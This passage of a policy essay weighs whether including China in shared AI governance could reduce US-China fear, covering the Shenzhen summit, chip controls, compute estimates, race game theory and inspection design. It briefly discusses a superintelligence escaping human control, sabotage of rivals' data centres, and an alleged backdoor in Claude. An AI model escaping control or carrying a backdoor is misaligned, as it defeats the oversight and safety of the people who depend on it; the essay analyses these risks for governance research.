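On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

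It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the NPR report on Trump's press conference the next day, also mentions neither. Neither account reports that officials exchanged testing methods or defined an incident, though they may have met without publicity.

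The two sides also described the AI discussion differently. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and should ensure AI always remains under human control. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without giving details or a date. This was a change from September, when he said before meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

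Bessent went further in a television interview on 20 November, saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

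Xi's remark about human control only weakly supports Bessent's claim. China's science ministry used almost the same words in 2021, Xi had repeated them in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, and they apply to AI in general without mentioning armed forces. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) summarises a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued in Shenzhen, so the setting did not prevent written security commitments. Perhaps the leaders agreed on military AI only in conversation, or Bessent overstated a general exchange.

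If there was an agreement, it is unclear what it means. The Czech site Centrum.cz asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation takes part in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits. He also said that China's armed forces had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an adversary.

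Such a promise is weak evidence of peaceful intent, since even a hostile government wants to control its own weapons and neither side has to allow verification. It might still prevent some accidents, even between governments that distrust each other, if it led military officials to work out which decisions a machine must never make.

### Are the two governments less afraid?

No one has published a measurement of how the new dialogue has affected officials' fear. Public strategies, trade restrictions, polls and experts' accounts give only indirect evidence.

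The United States treats AI as a contest with China, and shared institutions as part of that contest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, aimed in part to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. An American government with this view could sit in every body in the table and see China's presence there as another reason to worry. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao says placed the subject firmly within national security. He also finds Chinese policy contradictory, because Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them.

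Officials' language did not soften much after the September agreement either. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump said at his press conference that whoever wins in AI wins. Both men were speaking to a domestic audience, so their words may exaggerate what they believe. But the stated reason for talking has also stayed much the same. In September 2025, Adam Smith, a senior Democratic congressman visiting Beijing, warned of a great risk that either side would misjudge the other's capabilities (Edgar, 2025, *US lawmaker warns of military 'misunderstanding' risk with China*). Bessent was still warning of misunderstanding fourteen months later.

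On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Under the new limits, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is still the H200, one level below the company's best. Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply. A country that feared Washington might cut it off would also build its own supply.

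These controls are not a direct measure of American fear. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the Trump administration. Those divisions had become more visible during a spying scandal involving Nvidia. Trump's position on chips has also shifted back and forth, and after the summit he said he would sell China older ones but could accept selling none. Still, the controls show that the dialogue had not made Washington confident enough to relax them.

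Suspicion has spread from chips to finished products. Xiao cites American restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and on connected power inverters, which link solar panels and batteries to the grid. In China, a national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Some of these measures may address real security problems, but they also follow the pattern of a security dilemma.

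The Pew and Carter Center polls on whether each public sees the other country as an enemy or a threat predate the September agreement, so they cannot show whether it helped. They also cover attitudes toward the other country as a whole, so they cannot separate worry about its AI from worry about trade. Pew's question about who is ahead in AI is closer to the subject, but it measures views of ability, not intentions. To learn whether an agreement reduces fear, researchers could ask the same people in both countries, before and after it, how likely they think the other government is to use AI to harm them.

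Experts closer to the talks mostly describe growing mistrust. Xiao thinks the two governments increasingly agree that AI safety is a strategic issue, but that strategic mistrust has grown at the same time. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Xi and Trump in 2026, but did not expect it to change the American choice to compete with China. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage. An American official might accept that description and consider the arrangement reasonable, while a Chinese official might find it worrying for the same reason.

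Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes each side reluctant to make concessions. McGuire still values dialogue as a way to build confidence, and other experts who spoke to VOA would have considered an exchange of views about AI risks in November a success. These are the informed opinions of people who follow the talks, some of whom work in institutions with ties to one government, and they don't include any comparison of officials' fear before and after the talks.

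The largest body of systematic evidence concerns policy. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports on an analysis of 1,041 documents at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. The documents span a decade and come from nine international bodies, according to Turbov, who names eight: the United Nations, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers expected policies to split along geopolitical lines but found similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for what algorithms do, protecting data and helping workers adapt.

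The bodies often reach the same goal by different means. To let people challenge AI decisions, APEC relies on officials' approval before a system goes into use, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov argues that such agreement is more durable than a negotiated treaty, because each body reached it by facing the same problems and does not depend on good relations among the others. He concludes that countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules.

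This is useful evidence about whether policies converge, but not about whether fear falls. Only four of the eight bodies that Turbov names, the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, APEC and the G20, include both the United States and China. Their documents also record what members could agree to publish, which is unlikely to include their fears about each other. And similar priorities can come from fear as easily as from trust. If both governments decide that AI is vital to national security, their policies will look more alike, and each will have a stronger reason to watch the other.

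## Which conditions of the European case are missing in AI governance?

Three conditions clearly helped to calm France after 1950: American troops in West Germany, a shared enemy, and a rival weakened by occupation and partition. The United States and China have none of these, and most of the other European conditions are missing too. The danger from AI might take the place of the shared enemy, and governments could count computer chips much as the Coal and Steel Community counted steel.

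| Condition in Europe | Did it reduce French fear? | The United States and China in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger ally kept troops in the rival's territory | Yes | Missing; each can only deter the other |
| Both faced a more dangerous enemy | Yes, at the start | Possible substitute: the danger from AI itself |
| Partition and occupation had weakened the rival | Yes | Missing |
| Members pooled an industry essential for war | Probably | Missing; chips are the nearest equivalent |
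| The rival accepted limits on its weapons | Probably | Missing, apart from an unpublished understanding on military AI |
| The institution had years to work before a serious crisis | Probably | Doubtful |
| The rival had equal standing | Not shown | Equal in form, far apart in computing power |
| Leaving would have been costly | Not shown | Missing; dependence on foreign chips might serve |
| The rival was a democracy | Not shown | Missing in China |
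| Trade and incomes grew quickly | Not shown | Partly present, but both want to depend less on each other |

### No victor and no protector

Nobody has defeated the United States or China, so nobody can win over either country by lifting postwar limits on its industry, as the Allies did with West Germany. American export controls on chips come closest to the old limits on German steel, because Washington could relax them in return for China joining a shared AI institution. But the Allies could risk letting German steel recover while West Germany had no army and foreign troops were stationed there. China has a large army and nuclear weapons, and Washington regards its advantage in chips as a large part of its lead in AI.

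In Europe, the United States could protect France if the new institutions failed. The two leaders in AI are also the world's two strongest states, so no third country could protect one from the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes one possible substitute for an outside protector, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each government could cripple the other's most ambitious AI projects, for instance by attacking data centres, which would deter both from seeking a decisive lead.

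In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry that such a standoff would be unstable, because it would last only if each side could see the other's projects clearly and kept the means to damage them. They rate the risk of war as high. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI instead. Even if threats of sabotage kept the peace, they would be a poor replacement for American troops, because a threat deters a government only if it stays worried. The troops gave France a reason to stop worrying about West Germany.

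China's lack of democracy may matter less, since the French record does not show that democracy reduced fear by itself.

### A fast technology in private hands

Steel changed little between Schuman's proposal in 1950 and the start of the Community in 1952, but AI changes far more in two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about sixfold in two years. If such growth continued, about 60% of the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old at any time.

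Many international agreements take much longer to set up than the Community did. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They expect a central AI body to be especially slow, because negotiations over a new technology tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more about it than governments do. Informal groups of like-minded states may act faster, but for AI that probably means one group around the United States and another around China.

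An AI institution would also have little time to earn trust. After four years of joint control over coal and steel, most of the French still did not approve of West Germany. If quarterly sales of AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would be almost 40 times as large after the same length of time.

Private companies own most of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs from these and other cloud companies. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at 63% in early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

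The High Authority could oversee private companies in 1952, when officials understood how steel was made. Governments now depend heavily on AI companies to tell them what a new model can do, so a government could sign an agreement in good faith without knowing whether its own companies were complying with it.

### Is China a peer?

France and West Germany were similar enough in size for equal votes to look reasonable. The United States and China are much further apart in compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), although estimates of the gap vary.

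According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on an Oxford University website, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) contains the same American and Chinese figures, but as shares of the performance of machines in one dataset. Such counts probably miss most of the world's chips. The memo puts American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI later estimated that Google alone had about 5 million.

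Newer estimates of China's share are lower. In April 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. Its October 2026 estimate puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

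Smuggling may explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million are about a quarter of the world's total, as Epoch AI believes, the smuggled chips would add roughly three percentage points to China's share. The true figure could be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

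Compute is only one measure of rank in AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points to China's protected home market and production capacity, and argues that the United States could match that scale only as part of a coalition. JPMorganChase also cites China's engineers, energy infrastructure and low-cost models. Chinese leaders can therefore reasonably see their country as a peer of the United States, while American leaders can point to a sevenfold lead in compute.

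An institution that gave the two countries equal votes might satisfy neither. If they were its only members, the United States would have 50% of the votes but 88% of their combined compute, a gap of 38 percentage points. In 1952, the gap between West Germany's share of votes and its economic weight was only 9 points. American officials would probably see equal votes as a large concession.

Equal votes would also do little for Beijing if the rules preserved the American lead. If members capped their compute at present levels, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. An equal cap at the Chinese level would require the United States to shut down about 86% of its capacity. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The study also argues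 that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

Other countries are even further from being peers. Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies must choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind, unless they pool their chips, researchers and data. Their proposed partnership would leave out both leaders, so it would not directly reduce the leaders' fear of each other.

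### A shared danger instead of a shared enemy

The Soviet threat gave France a reason to accept German recovery. Some researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, could give the United States and China a similar reason to cooperate. A system that escaped human control would threaten both.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

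The race could start a war, because a decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a rival about to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres first. An American project could avoid this risk only if China did not understand what was at stake, could not see how close the project was to success, or thought it had a good chance of winning. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States probably could not hide such a large project. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

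The winner might also lose control of the system, which by assumption could defeat any army, including its maker's. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy, which many supporters of a race want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer a world in which neither races. They call this a trust dilemma and contrast it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table lists Washington's payoff first and Beijing's second. The trust dilemma column uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. They describe the prisoner's dilemma only in words, so the 12 that replaces the 2 in its column is illustrative.

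| Washington | Beijing | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Races | Holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, if Beijing holds back, Washington gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it should race only if it expects Beijing to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington gets 12 by racing while Beijing holds back, so it would race even if it firmly believed that Beijing would hold back.

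Washington doesn't need to trust Beijing completely to hold back. In the trust dilemma, if q is the chance that Beijing holds back, holding back is worth 10q to Washington and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better when q is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each side, Washington would need to be more than 50% sure that Beijing would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman think the real gap in value is very wide, so even imperfect checks on each other's projects could be enough.

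If AI competition is a trust dilemma, the case for including rival states is strong, because each side's only reason to race is fear that the other will. An institution that reduced this fear could stop the race.

### Would governments fear the machine more than the rival?

That conclusion depends on how governments compare an uncontrolled AI with a rival's victory. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building looks safer, so it builds. To reverse that choice, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

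Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, show how one model can produce either game. Two countries try to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could replace human thinking in most work. Each goes at a baseline pace or accelerates. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain, before the danger, of

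(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the harm from the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, where both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. The governments race if both put the harm at 1, but they can hold back together if both put it at 3.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, similarly suggests that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments make the same estimate of the danger. In practice, each may think its own laboratories are careful and the other's are reckless. Bessent's warning about "dangerous" Chinese models suggests that he worries more about China's AI than about American AI.

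The distance between the competitors also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from an uncontrolled system in multiples of the value of winning safely. Take their case in which the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas give these results:

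| Harm from an uncontrolled system | Evenly matched states | One state has a 90% chance of winning at equal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.3 | Both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 3 | Both pause if they trust each other | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Evenly matched states both race until the harm reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning. When one state has a large lead, it stops racing at about 1.0 times, but the state behind continues until 3.7 times. A mutual race is therefore more likely when the states are close, but a clear American lead would not by itself persuade China to stop. China would have to fear the technology more than it would if the two countries were level.

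Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. They cite open letters from AI researchers, polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. One poll found that 61% of Americans believed AI posed risks to humanity. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but much of it comes from the West. It also does not show how either government ranks the danger of losing control against the danger from its rival.

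There is also some evidence that belief in AI's power makes people more competitive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to an AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A government that takes superintelligence seriously has more reason to want it first, as well as more reason to fear losing control of it.

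The Soviet threat made German soldiers useful to France because they could help defend it, but the danger of an uncontrolled AI would not make China's laboratories useful to the United States in that way. Unless those laboratories were working on safety, they would be one more place where a disaster could begin, so the shared danger might make Washington more afraid of China.

### Chips as the new coal and steel

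Chips could give the kind of early warning that Schuman expected from coal and steel output. Barnett and Scher note that training frontier models takes many thousands of advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman think the data centres that house these chips are so large that governments could easily observe their construction without the other side's help.

Chips are also physical, so each one can be in only one country at a time, and factories can make only so many. Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are much harder to track, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. But the thief would still need many chips to run the copy on a large scale.

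Counting chips has already exposed one apparent evasion of export controls. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But the counts are rough. Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips.

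A count of a country's computing power also doesn't show what the country uses it for. Counts of steel had the same weakness, because steel could go into bridges or tanks. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the economy does not depend on the technology. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence could meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nothing would yet depend on the result. They accept that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

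Chips can be monitored, as coal and steel were, but the Coal and Steel Community could also tax and regulate the firms it monitored. The United States and China have given no joint body such powers over chips.

### What would a government lose by leaving?

The binding model requires a member to lose at least as much by leaving as it would gain. In the trust dilemma, the danger itself creates this loss, so no institution has to punish a state that abandons mutual restraint. The state's payoff falls from 10 to at most 2.

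However, the penalty exists only if the government believes in the danger. If its engineers told it they could control a superintelligence, the expected loss from racing would shrink just as the prize came within reach. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a government's calculation when its survival is at stake, which is partly why they rely on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

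Dependence on foreign chips could provide a more tangible penalty, at least for China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. American controls on such equipment raise China's cost of mass-producing chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

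China's dependence on American chips does not currently keep it in any institution. It faces export controls whether or not it belongs to an AI body, so it would lose no chips by leaving one. Washington could change that by selling China better chips only while it remained a member.

A cut-off would then do more damage because the technology grows so quickly. Suppose China had 10% of the world's compute when it left, received no new chips, and the world's total grew 2.5 times a year. Its share would fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Smuggling and domestic production would reduce the loss, and China would keep the chips it already had. A loss spread over two years might not deter China from leaving if it expected a decisive breakthrough within months.

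The United States would have less to lose. It depends on China for some critical parts of the hardware supply chain, according to JPMorganChase, but China can already restrict those with or without a shared AI body. Both governments are also trying to reduce their dependence on each other, and if they succeed, a threat to cut off supplies will restrain neither.

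## Does including a rival hand it capabilities or a veto, and can design prevent that?

Including a rival can give it useful knowledge and a way to obstruct the other members. How much it gains depends on what the members share and how they make decisions. Sharing a warning about an accident reveals much less than training a model together. Design can't remove the risk entirely, because inspections that reassure one government about a rival's AI projects may also help that government attack them.

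### The case for keeping a rival out

Research meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks could also be used to train it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, including Chinese companies under export controls.

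Safer technology can also encourage riskier behaviour. According to RAND, American officials did not want to give Pakistan permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness with better control over them. An army might likewise trust a more controllable AI system with decisions it would otherwise leave to people.

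Leakage matters most when one side is well ahead. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science and power, China was behind in every area and eager to learn. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the later success of China's nuclear industry to its systematic acquisition of foreign technology. Some of that technology was deliberately sold, as in Westinghouse's 2007 contract to supply China with four reactors, which included technology transfer.

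A rival can also obstruct an organisation from inside. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia, a member, has blocked updates to the Arrangement's control lists.

Membership may make a rival look more trustworthy than it is. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no inspections that might have caught it. NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, argues that Washington makes such cheating easier because, to protect the negotiating process, it is reluctant to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The record is more mixed,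 since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

Many supporters of excluding China would still bargain with it eventually, from a stronger position. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred accepting the same terms to competing.

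Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible institution for this approach. The United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies would agree on a pilot project, buy the next generation of chips together and train a frontier model. If that worked, they would build larger clusters of chips, then absorb competing Western projects by giving the partnership priority access to the best chips. Agreements with adversaries would come in the fifth and last phase. Even then, China would not join the project itself, because Belfield thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptably high.

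Belfield expects an allied project to frighten China less than a purely American one would, because an American president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if allies and companies had to agree to it first. The partners would also need to tell each other when they were starting a training run and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of those records to Beijing. Belfield compares only private, national and allied projects in the West, and dismisses a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable" without rating it.

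### Would exclusion stop China or just delay it?

The plan to bargain later also has a commitment problem. Belfield thinks an adversary with no hope of winning the race could submit to American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten to use force. If China expected an offer only after it had lost, it would have a reason to make threats earlier, while they could still work. China would also have to trust the partnership to keep its promises after gaining a large lead.

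Excluding a rival from an institution doesn't keep it from getting the technology. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels on a widely used RAND scale, and that stopping a determined state would take the fourth or fifth. The American atomic bomb project excluded the Soviet Union, but one of its scientists passed its secrets to Moscow. He was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship.

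Critics also argue that exclusion leads a rival to build its own version, and often cite China's space station. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and several European countries began assembling the International Space Station in 1998. China was not a partner, although a Chinese vice-minister said in 2007 that the country hoped to take part. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. China launched the first part of its station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished building it in 2022. In 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to fly there.

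But China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a station as its final goal. That was before Russia joined the American station project and nineteen years before Congress passed its restriction, so exclusion can't have given China the idea, though it did leave China with fewer reasons to change its plans. Russia also sold China spacecraft technology in the 1990s. American policy may have slowed the Chinese station, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

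The International Space Station does not show that membership reduces fear. Russia was a full partner, and from 2011 to 2020 American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft. The partnership survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but NATO members still grew more afraid of Russia.

Belfield considers the station a poor model for AI because its work has little military use. Frontier AI's military value would make it harder to share, but would also give China a stronger reason to build its own if it were excluded. Exclusion could still be worthwhile if it gave the leader enough time. RAND argues that even a few months' lead might matter if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. To use that time well, the leader would have to work on safety or negotiate a settlement.

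### Enough inspection, but not too much

If rivals agree to limit a weapon, each needs to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this checking is usually the obstacle to an agreement. Inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

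A simplified example shows how these two requirements can conflict. One state promises not to build a weapon, and another inspects it. The first state gains 6 if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. The inspecting state gets 5 by keeping the agreement. If it attacks or arms itself instead, it gets 2 with no information from inspections, and more as its inspectors learn more. Inspections expose fewer military secrets in the "mild" column below than in the "severe" column.

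| Chance of catching a cheat | Average value of cheating | Value of breaking the deal, mild | Value of breaking the deal, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 70% | −1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 80% | −2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The inspected state stops cheating once inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. The inspecting state keeps the agreement as long as breaking it is worth no more than 5. In the mild case, any detection rate from 60% to 75% satisfies both conditions. In the severe case, the inspected state still cheats if the rate is below 60%, but the inspecting state breaks the agreement if it is above 50%, so no rate works, even though both states might prefer an agreement to an arms race.

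If inspections exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible. Even if successful cheating were worth 16 instead of 6, inspections that caught 80% of cheats would still be enough, and the inspecting state would have no new reason to attack. Coe and Vaynman reach the same result in their full model, where even a strong temptation to cheat doesn't rule out an agreement if monitoring is good enough and safe enough. In that case, neither government needs to trust the other's intentions.

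Designers can therefore try to make inspections reveal less, or raise the penalty for cheating. If the penalty in the example rose from 4 to 9, a 40% chance of detection would deter cheating, and even the severe case would have a workable range, from 40% to 50%.

Coe and Vaynman's case of Iraq shows how a state's fear of what inspections will reveal can make other states more afraid of it. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use information from the inspections to overthrow him. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful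 arms limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage.

Coe and Vaynman also examine the Cold War, and note that their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. States also had other reasons to arm, so the problem didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. It is still good evidence that fear of inspection can block agreements between very different governments.

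The problem is worse when the activity being limited is small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work. It is also worse in closed states and at military sites, where inspectors may come across other secrets. AI has several of these features, but they matter much more for some kinds of cooperation than for others.

### What four kinds of cooperation would reveal

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets outside AI, or create openings for sabotage. They judge shared protocols and research on verification safer to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or tests of models. They relied on expert judgement and did not measure actual leaks or try to estimate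 the benefits of cooperation.

| Activity | What it could reassure a rival about | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | An intrusion or failure was an accident | Weaknesses in models and networks |
| Exchange of testing methods | Developers can recognise a dangerous model before release | Ways to draw out or train dangerous abilities |
| Monitoring of compute | Nobody is secretly training a very large model | Locations, defences and weak points of data centres |
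| Joint model development | What the shared project is building | Training methods and possibly the finished model |

Incident alerts are the easiest kind of exchange to limit, because the two governments could agree in advance on what the first message should contain. RAND recommends incident reporting as a subject for talks because it need not involve technical details. China also had experience to share, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of reporting.

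An explanation of what went wrong could reveal far more than the alert. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's manufacturer, helped review the failure and sent findings to China without an export licence. American officials concluded that the advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, and Loral later paid a penalty. After a break-in by an AI agent, the agent's owner could reveal less by helping to stop the damage without explaining how the agent got in. But the other government would then have less evidence that the break-in was an accident.

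Testing methods vary much more in sensitivity. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in developing common software for running tests, and Britain already makes its own, Inspect, publicly available. The instructions that bring out a model's full abilities are more sensitive, because a rival could use a new technique to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some products.

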